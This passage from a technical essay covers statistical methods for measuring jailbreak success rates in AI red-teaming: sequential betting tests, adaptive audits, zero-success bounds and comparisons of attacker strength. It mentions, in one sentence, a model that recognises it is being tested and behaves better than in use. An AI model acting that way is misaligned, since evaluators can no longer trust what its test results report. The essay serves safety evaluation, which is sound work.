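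Wald's original test also had a lower boundary for stopping when the evidence favours the hypothesis. A tester can do something similar by adding a second bettor, who bets against a success rate of at least 30%. This bettor's capital is the reciprocal of the first one's, so each failure multiplies it by 9/7 and each success divides it by 3. Twelve failures in a row bring it to 20.4, enough to reject rates of 30% and above. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, describe the same reciprocal method for stopping a medical trial when the treatment is unlikely to be useful. Each of the two tests has its own 5% risk of error.

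### Runs that finish at different times

Red teamers often run many conversations in parallel. Counting only the finished runs biases early results toward success, because a success can finish after one turn but a failure takes all ten. Suppose a tester starts 100 runs at once, the true ASR@10 is exactly 10%, and the hazard is the same at every turn. After three turns, about three runs will have succeeded and none will have reached the ten-turn limit. If the tester counts only finished runs, three successes and no failures give a score of 27 and a false alarm.

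The tester can avoid this by numbering the runs before they start and entering the outcomes in that order, waiting for any run that hasn't finished. The 5% limit still applies even if later successes are already visible, because it covers the highest score reached at any point in the planned order.

Several runs on the same goal should enter the score together, because their outcomes aren't independent draws from the population of goals. The tester can use the share of a goal's runs that succeeded, y, which lies between 0 and 1. With a hypothesised maximum rate p₀, the multiplier is

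1 + λ(y − p₀)

where λ sets the size of the bet and can't exceed 1/p₀. With p₀ = 0.1 and λ = 2.22, this gives 3 for y = 1 and 7/9 for y = 0, as before. If half of a goal's runs succeed, it gives 1.89.

None of this corrects the judge's errors. With the independent 2% false positive rate used earlier, a model that never complies would have a judged ASR@10 of 18%, so rejecting the hypothesis of a 10% ASR@10 would be correct for the judge's verdicts but wrong for the model's actual behavior.

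### A poor bet loses time

The tester can choose any bet without affecting the 5% limit, as long as they choose it before seeing the outcome. The choice affects how long it takes to detect a high success rate. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) used this kind of e-process to certify that systems of AI agents were reliable enough. In its simulations, certification took an average of 14.6 tasks with the best bet and 403.9 with the worst, but the false certification rate stayed below 5% for every bet tested.

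A bet in the right direction can still lose money. In the test of 10% against 30%, the capital tends to shrink if the true rate is below about 18.6%. If ASR@10 is really 15%, the 10% hypothesis is false, but the tester will probably never reject it. A bet designed for 15%, with multipliers of 1.5 and 0.944, would probably lead to rejection, but only after about 245 runs, because 10% and 15% are hard to tell apart.

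A tester who doesn't know what rate to expect can split the starting dollar among several bettors, each betting on a different rate, and use their total capital. If five bettors get 20 cents each, the total is always at least a fifth of what the best bettor would have had with the whole dollar. When the true rate is 30% and one of the five bets on it, splitting the dollar adds at most about ten runs on average.

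The bets can also change as results come in. In Polson and Zantedeschi's simulation, the bet on each toss used the rate of heads so far, with half a head and half a tail added so that the prediction was never 0% or 100%. By the same rule, after four successes in nine runs, the prediction for the next run would be 4.5 / 10, or 45%. This is valid because each prediction uses only earlier outcomes. It would not be valid to fit the best rate to all nine runs and then use it to score those same runs.

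### An interval that holds throughout

A test checks one possible rate, such as 10%. To get an interval, the tester runs a separate test of every possible rate and keeps those not yet rejected. With 95% probability, the true rate stays in the interval the whole time. This series of intervals is called a confidence sequence. The tester can look at it after every run and stop when the interval is narrow enough, or when it lies entirely above or below a safety threshold. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) uses bets to build such sequences for the mean of any quantity with known upper and lower limits.

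One simple version divides each starting dollar evenly among bets on all rates from 0 to 1. After s successes and f failures, the capital in the test of rate p is

B(s + 1, f + 1) / (pˢ(1 − p)ᶠ)

where B is the beta function. With no successes in 100 runs, this is 1 / (101 × (1 − p)¹⁰⁰). It reaches 20 at p = 7.3%, so the 95% confidence sequence runs from 0 to 7.3%. A one-sided interval planned for exactly 100 runs has an upper limit of 3.0%.

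Checking at any time explains only part of this difference. A bettor who put everything on a rate of zero would also get 3.0%, because their capital after 100 failures is 1 / (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, where p is the rate being tested. But they would lose all their capital at the first success, and the test could never reject anything afterwards. The uniform bettor keeps money on other rates in case successes occur. Some of that money is on very high rates such as 90%, which is wasteful if the tester only wants an upper limit. Spreading the money evenly over only the rates below the one being tested gives an upper limit of 4.4%. The tester has to choose between these methods before the first run, because picking the lowest of several limits afterwards would increase the error rate.

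The interval widens similarly for less extreme results. For 27 successes in 100 runs, the uniform method gives an interval of about 15% to 43%, compared with 18% to 36% for the textbook interval.

### When planned looks are better

Medical trials often use group sequential designs, in which researchers schedule interim looks at the data in advance and set a threshold for each so that the total false alarm rate stays within the limit. These designs are usually the better choice if a tester knows when they will look.

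The developer who will delay a release if ASR@10 exceeds 20% could plan to check the results after 50 goals and again after 100, and to raise the alarm if there are at least 17 successes at the first check or at least 28 at the second. If the true rate is 20%, the probability of reaching the threshold is 1.4% at the first check and 3.4% at the second, so the total false alarm rate is at most 4.9%. The table compares this plan with an e-process that bets on a rate of 30%.

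| Goals completed | Successes needed, two planned looks | Successes needed, e-process |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | no look allowed | 11 |
| 50 | 17 | 18 |
| 100 | 28 | 31 |
| 120 | no look allowed | 36 |
| 200 | no look allowed | 56 |

With the early look, the final threshold is still 28, as in the original plan. The e-process needs 31, but it lets the tester raise an alarm after any other goal too and continue past 100. With 27 successes after 100 goals, the capital is 3.3, and the tester may run the extra twenty goals and raise the alarm if nine of them succeed. This is valid only if the tester chose the e-process at the start, because switching to it after the planned test has failed to reject would add its false alarms to those of the first test.

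Sokolova and Sokolov compared a group sequential design with an e-process in simulated medical trials with 20 equally spaced looks and a 2.5% false alarm limit. The group sequential design detected a real treatment effect 86.1% of the time and the e-process 72.3%. Both used about 140 patients per group on average. Under continuous monitoring, the e-process had the higher detection rate. The gap therefore depends on the monitoring schedule, and the difference of 14 percentage points doesn't apply directly to red teaming.

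An e-process suits a campaign of unpredictable length, for example because an API provider may cut off access or a manager may extend the budget after seeing the first results. It also suits a test that another team may continue later, since the second team can start with the capital the first team ended with. A planned design suits a standard release test with a fixed number of goals and one or two scheduled reviews of the results.

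Both kinds of test, as described here, cover only one hypothesis about one success rate. Watching twenty categories of harm and reporting whichever reaches its threshold would give twenty chances for a false alarm. Comparisons between models need their own bets. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) presents a method that limits the chance of any false ranking among all pairs of models.

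### What if the attacker learns?

The 5% limit on false alarms is guaranteed only if each run's probability of success is at most 10% given everything that has happened before it. A 10% probability viewed from the start isn't enough. Bhardwaj and colleagues illustrate the difference with a single coin toss that determines every outcome in the test. Viewed from the start, each outcome has a 50% chance of success, but if the first is a success, so are all the rest. If the test's hypothesis is a 50% success rate and each success multiplies the capital by 1.5, the capital passes 20 after eight successes, so the test raises a false alarm half the time instead of 5% of the time.

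In a red-teaming version, an attacker might have a 10% chance of starting with a trick that works on every goal, and no chance of success without it. Viewed from the start, each run has a 10% success rate. If the attacker has the trick, the capital reaches 27 after three runs, so the alarm rate is 10%, twice the intended limit. The alarm is false if the estimand is the average over all the campaigns that might have taken place, but correct if it is the success rate in the campaign that did.

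Runs don't need to be independent as long as each run's probability of success, given the earlier runs, stays at or below 10%. An attacker may switch tactics or use an earlier failure to choose the next message. If doing so raises the probability above 10%, the hypothesis is false, and rejecting it is correct.

What the tester learns from such a rejection depends on the hypothesis. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, distinguish hypotheses about every moment from hypotheses about the average over time. Rejecting "the probability never exceeded 10%" shows only that it exceeded 10% at some point, possibly during one lucky phase of the campaign. Rejecting "the average so far is at most 10%" is more informative because it shows that the probability was above 10% on average.

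If the bet stays the same throughout, the test of 10% against 30% also covers the second hypothesis. For a given average success probability, the expected capital is highest when the probability is the same on every run, because a product of numbers with a fixed average is largest when they are equal. Changes in the success probability between runs therefore can't produce extra false alarms. If the tester raises the bet whenever the attacker seems to be improving, this argument no longer applies, but the guarantee for the first hypothesis still holds.

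Intervals raise the same issue. The uniform method above assumes one constant rate, whereas Choe and Ramdas built confidence sequences for an average that can change over time. They used them to compare two baseball forecasters over 25,165 games and found, with 95% confidence, that one forecaster's average score was ahead of the other's for most of that period.

If an attacker learns during the test, even a valid interval for its average success rate so far may not show how well it can attack now. Suppose its success probability is 5% for the first 100 runs and 25% for the next 100. The interval after 200 runs will be around the average of 15%, although the attacker now succeeds 25% of the time. To measure its current ability, the tester has to freeze the attacker's memory and start a new test on new goals. The order of the goals can create a similar drift, for instance if all the fraud requests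 come first, so the tester should shuffle them before starting.

### Does the reason for stopping matter?

Many statisticians reject the idea that a tester's reason for stopping should affect the conclusions. Suppose two testers want to test whether ASR@10 is at least 10%. Both observe 2 successes in 60 runs, with the second success on the last run. Tester 1 had planned to do 60 runs, while Tester 2 had planned to stop at the second success.

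Tester 1's p-value is the probability of at most 2 successes in 60 runs at a rate of 10%, which is 5.3%. Tester 2's p-value is the probability that the second success takes at least 60 runs at the same rate, which is 1.5%. Only Tester 2 can reject the hypothesis at the 5% level, although their logs are identical.

The likelihood, the probability of the data as a function of the unknown rate p, is proportional to p²(1 − p)⁵⁸ for both testers, because their plans change only a constant that doesn't involve p. A Bayesian analysis combines the likelihood with a prior distribution for p, so both testers reach the same conclusion if they start with the same prior. With a uniform prior, both find a 4.9% probability that ASR@10 exceeds 10%. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, calls this the stopping rule principle and uses it to justify stopping AI evaluations early. It seems strange that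 evidence about a model should depend on what a tester would have done if the results had been different.

The frequentist reply is about how often a method misleads the people who use it. Sokolova and Sokolov simulated a rule that declares a treatment effective once the Bayesian probability that it is better exceeds 97.5%. With 20 looks, the rule declared a useless treatment effective about 13.5% of the time, against an intended limit of 2.5%. Reducing the error rate to 2.5% required a threshold of about 99.8%, and the rule then detected an effective treatment 68.8% of the time, slightly less often than the e-process did. A developer who can choose when to stop can benefit from such a rule, deliberately or not.

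A Bayesian can answer that 13.5% is the error rate for treatments with exactly no effect. If the effects of real treatments followed the prior distribution, the stated probabilities would be right on average under any stopping rule. The argument is valid, but it requires an accurate prior. In safety testing, the developer and an outside reader may have very different priors, and the reader may not trust the developer's.

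The two sides agree in the simplest case. The score made of 3s and 7/9s is both a likelihood ratio and the Bayes factor for a rate of 30% against a rate of exactly 10%. A Bayesian can use it as evidence, and Ville's inequality limits its false alarms. The two sides disagree when the hypothesis covers a range of rates and the Bayesian averages over it. As Polson and colleagues explain, such a Bayes factor has an expected value of 1 only when the true rate is drawn from the prior for the hypothesis. Suppose the prior for "at most 10%" is uniform, with an average of 5%. On the first run, a success then multiplies the score by 0.3 / 0.05 = 6 and a failure multiplies it by 0.7 / 0.95 = 0.74. If the true rate is 10%, the average multiplier is 1.26, so the bettor has an advantage even though the hypothesis is true.

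Pilditch's own method aims for a precise estimate instead of a verdict, so it stops testing a question, or a whole task, when the Bayesian interval for its success rate is narrow enough. In nine retrospective trials of about 2,000 planned responses each, it would have avoided 57% to 97% of the responses and changed the average score by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Stopping for precision gives a tester less room to chase a desired result than stopping at a favourable score. It is still risky when successes are rare, because an early series of failures produces a narrow interval near zero. Pilditch's software therefore multiplies the interval's width by five when the estimated rate is below 1%, though none of the nine trials had a rate that low.

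The method also assumes that the responses in each group are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. Pilditch warns that this assumption could fail if the model changes during the test or the tester chooses questions based on earlier results. An attacker who learns during the test would also violate it. In a separate simulation, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes this to the limited sample size rather than a flaw in the statistical model, and says the method guarantees an interval's width but not its coverage.

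The Bayesian approach is reasonable for deciding how to spend an internal testing budget. But when a tester publicly states that a model passed a safety threshold, readers need protection against the tester having stopped at a convenient time. An e-process provides that protection without requiring readers to accept the tester's prior.

### Choosing the next goal in a fixed set

Many red-teaming tests use a fixed set of goals, and a developer may have results for the same goals from earlier models. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) uses such records to predict how a new model will do on each question and to select the most informative questions. Random selection needed up to five times as many questions to produce intervals as narrow. But the tester has to fix the number of questions in advance. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation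 of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) uses the same idea to build a confidence sequence, which lets the tester stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough.

Their work concerns correct answers to benchmark questions, but the calculation is the same for successful attacks. Let N be the number of goals and p̂ᵢ the predicted probability of success on goal i. At each step, the tester draws a goal, with probability qᵢ for goal i, runs the attack and records Z as 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. One run then gives an estimate of the average success rate over all N goals:

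estimate = average of all predictions + (Z − p̂ᵢ) / (N × qᵢ)

In a hypothetical collection of 200 goals, the average prediction is 20%, and the tester draws a goal with a prediction of 60%. If all goals are equally likely to be drawn, N × qᵢ is 1, and the estimate is 0.6 after a success or −0.4 after a failure. If this goal is instead twice as likely to be drawn as average, the correction is half as large, and the estimate is 0.4 after a success or −0.1 after a failure. A single estimate can be absurd, but the average over many draws is correct even if the predictions are poor, because the second term corrects their errors.

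The tester then bets on whether this estimate will be above or below each candidate success rate, and keeps the candidates whose capital stays under 20. Good predictions make the estimates less noisy, so the capital for wrong candidates grows faster. Hsu and Shekhar also study a likelihood-ratio version. For each candidate rate, it compares the predictions with the closest set of goal-by-goal probabilities whose average equals that rate. This version would be the best possible method if the predictions were exactly right, but prediction errors hurt it more than they hurt the betting version.

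In the betting version, choosing goals selectively forces smaller bets, which slow the capital's growth and widen the intervals. A success on a rarely drawn goal produces a very large correction, and the bets must be small enough that no outcome can push the capital below zero. For a candidate rate of 10%, the largest allowed value of λ is 0.91 if all goals are equally likely. It falls to 0.10 if even one goal is ten times less likely than that.

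This helps explain why, in experiments on synthetic data, drawing questions uniformly at random was often about as good as the more elaborate rules, and sometimes better. No rule was best in every setting. The elaborate rules performed worst when the new model differed from the earlier ones, which is likely in red teaming if a developer has just changed the safety training. Hsu and Shekhar describe their paper as preliminary, and they didn't test the rules on real models or attacks. For now, uniform random selection with betting is a sensible default.

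The resulting interval covers only the average over the N goals in the collection. To make a statement about a wider population, the tester has to allow for the collection being a sample. *CELEUS* (2026) does this by dividing the permitted error into two parts, one for the questions not yet asked and one for the difference between the collection and the population. Suppose a tester has 500 randomly drawn goals and reserves 1 percentage point of a 5% error rate for the second part. Hoeffding's inequality, a simple bound, then adds 7.3 percentage points to each side of the interval. The tester can reduce that margin only by drawing more goals, not by doing more runs on the same 500.

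## What can an adaptive search for failures prove?

Red teamers who draw goals at random with recorded probabilities can estimate the average success rate in a way that is correct in the long run. Most instead find a weak spot, try variations on it and neglect areas where the target model seems solid. This finds more failures, but the resulting success rate no longer describes any population of goals. The search can still support the claim that the model has a weakness, or that this particular search didn't find one.

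### Why the average is out of reach

In an invented population, fraud requests make up 10% of goals. Attacks succeed on 40% of them and on 2% of all other goals, so the average success rate is 5.8%. A tester tries ten goals of each kind, notices the difference and spends another 80 runs on fraud. About 36 of the 100 runs will succeed, mostly because the tester spent 90 of them on fraud.

*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated adaptive search from Microsoft Research. The system often picks its next risk category by drawing a plausible failure rate for each category, based on the results so far, and testing the one with the highest draw. The paper states that the failure rates the system reports don't estimate how often failures occur in deployment. When a person chooses goals by hunch, weighting can't correct for the selective testing, because nobody knows the probability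 of choosing each goal.

Looking at one category at a time doesn't solve the problem. In *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019) identify three sources of bias in such averages, one of which is deciding how much to test a category based on its results. Suppose a category has a true success rate of 50%, and the tester runs it a second time only if the first run succeeds. The observed rate is then 0% half the time, 50% a quarter of the time and 100% a quarter of the time, for an average of 37.5%. The average is too low because a second run can lower a rate that starts at 100%, but a rate that starts at 0% never gets a second run that could raise it. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) had already proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that this kind of selective sampling makes averages too low.

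The other two biases push the average up. One comes from stopping at a success, which is how averaging 1/T turned System A's 5% hazard into 15.8%. The other comes from choosing which category to report after seeing the results. If 20 categories all have a true rate of 10% and the tester runs each ten times, the highest observed rate will average about 30%. A search with all three biases can err in either direction, so the tester can't call the result a cautious estimate.

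### Two hypotheses about one search

Testers can be selective if the claim under test covers every group of goals. A developer who claims that attacks succeed on no more than 10% of any sizeable group can't object when the tester picks the most suspicious one, because the claim includes it. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues build a method on this idea in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026).

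They score each response, with higher scores better, and write V(S) for the model's average score on a group of inputs S. A failure mode is a group that makes up at least a share ε of the population and has V(S) below a threshold q. The method tests two hypotheses:

- The model's null: V(S) ≥ q for every group S with a share of at least ε.
- The auditor's null: by observation m at the latest, the search will have settled on groups with V(S) < q, and it will stay on such groups from then on.

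The auditor is whoever or whatever runs the search. Rejecting the model's null means the model has a failure mode, while rejecting the auditor's null means the model has passed this audit.

For red teaming, the score could be 1 if the model resists for ten turns and 0 if the attack succeeds. With q = 90% and ε = 5%, the null hypothesis for the model is that every group containing at least 5% of goals has an ASR@10 of at most 10%.

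At each step the auditor names a group, draws a random input from it and observes the score. The draw must be random. Suppose attacks always succeed on a scattered 0.4% of goals and never on the rest. Any group with 5% of the goals then has a success rate of at most 0.4 / 5 = 8%, so the model's null hypothesis is true. An auditor who recognised the vulnerable goals and picked them by hand would see only successes and wrongly reject the null hypothesis.

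### Three ways to bet against the model

The simplest test is a likelihood ratio, like the earlier test of 10% against 30%. The auditor fixes δ in advance and bets that V(S) is q − δ instead of q. With q = 0.9 and δ = 0.2, the multipliers are again 3 for a successful attack and 7/9 for a failed one. The 5% limit on false alarms holds no matter which groups the auditor picks.

A fixed bet is inefficient if the weak group's real success rate is far from 30%. Zhou and colleagues' second version sets the bet using earlier results. In their experiments, it averages over a list of possible scores below q and gives more weight to those that would have earned the most so far.

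Both versions lose capital while the auditor is still searching. With the multipliers above, 40 failed attacks in a row shrink one dollar to 0.004 cents, and 12 successes in a row are then needed to reach 20 dollars. The third version uses an idea from changepoint detection, which looks for the moment when a process changes. It divides the dollar among bets that start at different times, so some of the money is still intact when the search finds a weakness. With one cent on each of the first 100 possible starting times, six successes in a row after 40 failures are enough to reach 20 dollars. If the weakness turns up immediately, however, the split bets are slower, needing seven successes instead of the single bet's three.

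### Why nobody can pass the audit early

To pass the model, the auditor has to show that the search has not settled on a weak group. The test starts a new bet at observation m, this time on good scores. In the invented red-teaming version, the auditor could bet on a 2% attack success rate against the threshold of 10%. A failed attack multiplies the capital by 0.98 / 0.90 = 1.09 and a successful one by 0.02 / 0.10 = 0.2, so the capital can't reach 20 without at least 36 failed attacks. With m = 40, the model can't pass before run 75.

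Zhou and colleagues prove that a valid test gains nothing useful by starting before observation m. Suppose one search has found nothing after 20 observations and never will. A second search makes the same choices up to observation m − 1, then finds a failure mode and stays on it. The auditor's null is true of the second search, so a valid test may reject it at most 5% of the time. But at observation 20 the two searches produce the same data with the same probabilities, so the test can't reject more often for the first search. Before m, the test's chance of correctly passing a model is therefore no higher than its permitted rate of false passes.

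A larger m makes the audit more demanding. Zhou and colleagues recommend a larger m when failures would be serious or rare, and otherwise suggest setting m to the number of tests a typical user might try. For red teaming, the number of attempts a determined attacker might make would be more suitable, and it could be far larger.

The auditor can run both tests at once without halving the error rate for each, because the two nulls can't both be true. A search can't settle on a failure mode if the model has none. But both nulls are false when the model has a failure mode and the search misses it. An auditor who passes the model in that case correctly rejects the auditor's null, so the 5% limit on errors doesn't protect against passing a weak model.

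Another theorem closes this gap for an ideal auditor, whose search is certain to settle eventually on a failure mode if one exists. As m grows without limit, the two hypotheses become exact opposites, and passing the audit means that the model is robust. Some methods for choosing what to test have been proven to search this way under suitable conditions. But the theorem doesn't establish how large m must be, and an attacking language model has no such proof.

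### Simulated science failures and real clinical notes

Zhou and colleagues' first experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark. The researchers simulated failures by assigning an accuracy to each combination of subject and education level, with a threshold of 85%. Biology and physics always met the threshold. Chemistry accuracy was 25–40% in the worst setting, 60–77% in the mildest setting with a failure mode, and 92–96% in the setting without one. They ran each setting 100 times, with m = 40 and at most 250 questions per audit.

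The adaptive auditor trained small neural networks to predict from a question's text whether the model would answer correctly, and retrained them after every answer. It detected the failure most often when it combined learned bets with bets on different starting times. Splitting a fixed bet over starting times made little difference. An auditor who knew the failing group in advance could finish in 15 to 25 questions. None of the methods reported a failure mode in the setting without one, but that setting was easier than the hardest case for the guarantee, in which every group would be exactly at 85%.

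Auditors that used a sampling plan fixed in advance often passed models that had a failure mode. Zhou and colleagues point out that these results were mathematically correct, since the models had passed those audits, but that readers could easily mistake them for evidence of robustness. The weakness was also large, since it was in chemistry, which supplied 42% of the questions. A plan fixed in advance would have even more trouble finding a weakness that affected 5% of them.

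The paper's main text and appendix differ on an important detail of the adaptive auditor. In the main text, it draws from the 5% of questions with the lowest predicted accuracy, but in the appendix it usually takes the single lowest question, which is a form of hand-picking. Hand-picking couldn't cause excess false alarms here, because every question met the threshold in the setting with no failure mode, but it could with real questions of uneven difficulty.

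The second experiment used real errors. A language model had extracted 28 categories of information about patients' circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from 81 clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators in 88% of the 2,268 comparisons, but in only 58% of those in the worst category. Eleven categories fell below the threshold of 83%. In 40 repeated audits of up to 400 comparisons, the same combination of bets again did best among the adaptive methods. The auditor tested the least accurate categories much more often, even though it wasn't given the accuracy of any category. Each category makes up only 3.6% of the comparisons, so a failure mode with a 5% share had to include comparisons from at least two categories.

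### What a multi-turn version would need

In both experiments, the auditor only chose among fixed texts, whereas a red teamer also writes the attack. Neither experiment used jailbreaks or conversations.

A multi-turn version could treat each run, with a fixed turn limit, as one observation. Updating the capital after every turn would require a separate threshold for each turn, because the hazard changes during a conversation. The minimum of 75 runs in the invented example would take at most 750 turns, so the procedure itself is feasible.

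Defining the groups is harder. The auditor needs a population of goals, a way to draw at random from any group in it, and a good estimate of each group's share, but red teamers often invent goals as they go. In the second variant of the GPQA experiment, a language model wrote the questions. Zhou and colleagues explain that a failure mode detected this way may be rarer than ε in real use, and that a search that finds nothing has covered only the kinds of input the generator tends to produce.

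The hypothesis must also account for the attack. Zhou and colleagues assume that a group has one fixed average score, but an attacker who learns can raise the success rate on the same goals. The null hypothesis for the model could instead be that no permitted attack has more than a 10% chance of success within ten turns on a goal drawn from any sizeable group. The bets remain valid because, under this null, the limit applies to every run, whatever the attacker has learned. Rejecting it would show that at least one attack exceeded 10% on at least one group.

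Judge errors would do more harm in an adaptive search than in a random test, because an auditor looking for low scores will also tend to pick goals that the judge misreads. A person should therefore confirm each success before it counts toward the capital, and the attacker should resume any run that a false verdict ended early.

### When nothing succeeds

Many campaigns end without a success, but their results can still put an upper limit on the success rate p. The probability that n independent runs all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5%. That value is approximately 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. The limit is 3% for 100 failed runs, as given earlier, and 0.57% for 520.

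Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that don't appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who summarise such trials, also recommends checking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. A trial can record no headaches because the researchers never asked patients about them. In red teaming, the thoroughness of the search depends on both the attack and the judge.

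The usual reading of the rule of three requires random draws from the population of interest, which an adaptive search doesn't make. A narrower statement still holds if the tester fixed the number of runs in advance. After 100 adaptive runs without a success, the 95% upper limit on the average success probability of those runs is 3%, even if each choice depended on earlier results. This limit covers only the attacks that the search tried, given the information available at the time. The next 100 runs could have a much higher success rate.

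Software testers have studied this problem in fuzzing, the practice of feeding a program large numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. Modern fuzzers learn from earlier inputs, so their chance of finding a particular error rises as they run. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for fuzzers that don't learn substantially understate the remaining risk, so an engineer who relies on them may stop orders of magnitude too early. Böhme and colleagues instead get an upper bound on the remaining risk by estimating the probability that the next input will reach new parts of the program's code. Red teamers have no obvious equivalent, because a conversation can be new in too many ways to count.

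### How much evidence is in 520 clean prompts?

An upper limit doesn't tell a developer how far to change their mind. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures this by comparing two hypotheses, a harm rate p that would be too high and an acceptable rate half as large. If n independent prompts produce no harmful response, the likelihood ratio is

((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))ⁿ

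Kaur converts it to bits, where one bit of evidence doubles or halves the odds. The table gives results for 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench collection.

| Rates compared | No harmful responses | One harmful response |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 3.78 bits for the lower rate | 2.77 bits for the lower rate |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 1.88 bits for the lower rate | 0.88 bits for the lower rate |
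| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.38 bits for the lower rate | 0.63 bits for the higher rate |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.04 bits for the lower rate | 0.96 bits for the higher rate |

If a developer starts with even odds, 3.78 bits of evidence reduce the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%, while 0.04 bits reduce it only to a little over 49%. Under either hypothesis, 520 prompts would almost certainly not have revealed a rare harm. Changing the odds by a factor of ten takes 458 clean prompts when the higher rate is 1% and 46,049 when it is 0.01%.

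Kaur emphasises that at a 1% rate, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harmful response. Both results favour a 0.5% rate over a 1% rate, because even one harmful response in 520 prompts is fewer than either rate predicts. A 1% rate would produce about five, and a 0.5% rate between two and three.

These figures depend considerably on which hypotheses are compared. The same clean result gives 7.5 bits of evidence for a rate of zero over 1%, but only 0.76 bits for 0.9% over 1%. A developer could therefore make a test look more informative by choosing a more distant alternative. Evidence for 0.5% over 1% also doesn't make 0.5% likely, because the true rate could be anything. The upper limit of 0.57% doesn't require choosing an alternative, so it belongs next to any likelihood ratio. Kaur's conclusion about rare harms still holds, because even a comparison of 0.01% with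 zero gives less than 0.08 bits.

### When the prompts rise and fall together

The calculation also treats the 520 prompts as independent. Benchmark prompts often come in families of near-copies, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. As an approximate correction, Kaur suggests dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m now stands for the average family size and ρ for the correlation between responses within a family. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts count as about 274 independent ones, and the 3.78 bits fall to about 2.

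A condition that affects the entire test can do much more damage. In an invented example, a tester is 90% sure that attempts succeed independently 0.1% of the time. The tester gives the other 10% to the possibility that every attack works on the one day in five when a safety filter is down, and no attack works on other days. All the testing takes place on one day. After 100 failed attempts, the tester's confidence in the 0.1% rate rises slightly, to 91%. It falls to 81% after 1,000 failures and to 7% after 5,000. By then, a 0.1% rate should have produced about five successes, whereas a working filter would have blocked every attempt.

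*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) derives the same effect for safety-critical software. It finds the lowest confidence consistent with what an assessor believed before testing, allowing for doubts about independence. Unless the assessor was confident enough at the start, a growing record without failures eventually reduces confidence that the software is reliable. In the invented case, the decline would stop if the tester had allowed for a rate of exactly zero. Spreading the attempts over several days and accounts is a better remedy, because the tester can't learn what happens when the filter is down by making more attempts on the same day.

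### An attack that breaks everything

Each message in an adaptive campaign builds on the last, so the strongest kind of dependence is unavoidable. Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred related messages. A second trial has to start again with a different operator or random seed and no knowledge from the first.

This is less harsh than it sounds, because a campaign can have a high chance of success. Let a be the probability that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe model and b the probability that it succeeds against an acceptable one. A failed campaign then gives log₂((1 − b) / (1 − a)) bits of evidence that the model is acceptable.

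| Campaign | a | b | Evidence from one failed campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and selective | 90% | 10% | 3.17 bits |
| Strong against nearly everything | 90% | 85% | 0.58 bits |
| Equally strong against everything | 90% | 90% | 0 bits |
| Weak | 5% | 1% | 0.06 bits |

The first three rows use Kaur's illustrative numbers, and the last is a new hypothetical example. One failure of the selective campaign provides almost as much evidence as 520 clean prompts at a 1% harm rate. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of safe and unsafe models alike, it also fails against 10% of each, so neither result helps tell them apart. This can happen when the judge marks harmless answers as harmful, or when the attack draws out information too general to matter. A high attack success rate is therefore not enough to make a campaign's failure reassuring.

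If the same attack works on many other models, the comparison between the two hypotheses loses its value, but a confirmed harmful response still proves that the model can produce it.

To estimate a, Kaur recommends a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. The red team attacks it in the same way as the model under test. Suppose nine of ten independent campaigns against the control succeed. The estimate of a is 90%, but its 95% lower limit is only about 61%. With b = 10%, a failed campaign changes the odds by a factor of 9 using the estimate and 2.3 using the lower limit. Estimating b is even harder, because it requires a model that everyone already accepts as safe enough. The estimate of a from a control can also be too high if the model under test recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than it would in use.

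### What a pass from a weak attacker is worth

A developer who starts with even odds that the model is unsafe would still put the probability at 49% after the weak campaign in the table fails. It would take more than fifty independent failures of that campaign to lower the probability as much as one failure of the selective campaign.

Real attackers differ greatly in strength. Zhang, Lv and colleagues tested one target model, Kimi K2.6, with every pairing of seven attacking models and seven judges. The average failure rate was 12.7% when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the tests and 57.8% when GPT-5.5 did. Sending the original prompts unchanged produced failure rates between 0% and 5.5%, depending on the judge. The choice of attacker accounted for 73.9% of the variation among the 49 adaptive results, and the choice of judge for 5.6%. Each pairing was run only once, and the failures include false statements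 and needless refusals as well as harmful answers. Still, if a developer had required a failure rate below 20%, this target would have passed with only two of the seven attackers.

The gap can be even wider for a model with a specific defence. For one defence, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports an attack success rate of 2% on a fixed benchmark and 96% with an adaptive search.

Some developers report how much effort went into a search. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates that participants in a public bounty programme spent 4,720 hours trying to get past a set of filters, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Such figures help readers rule out a token effort, although this one depends partly on participants' own reports and may be too high. But hours can't replace a positive control. A few hours from a team that quickly breaks every known weak model could be stronger evidence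 of safety than thousands of hours from people who would also have failed against an unprotected model.

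## How should models be compared?

A developer deciding whether to replace one model with another needs to know the difference between their attack success rates more than either rate alone. For that comparison, Chouldechova and colleagues require that the two rates measure comparable things and measure them accurately. The tester's choices before the first run mostly determine whether a test meets those conditions.

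### Keeping everything else the same

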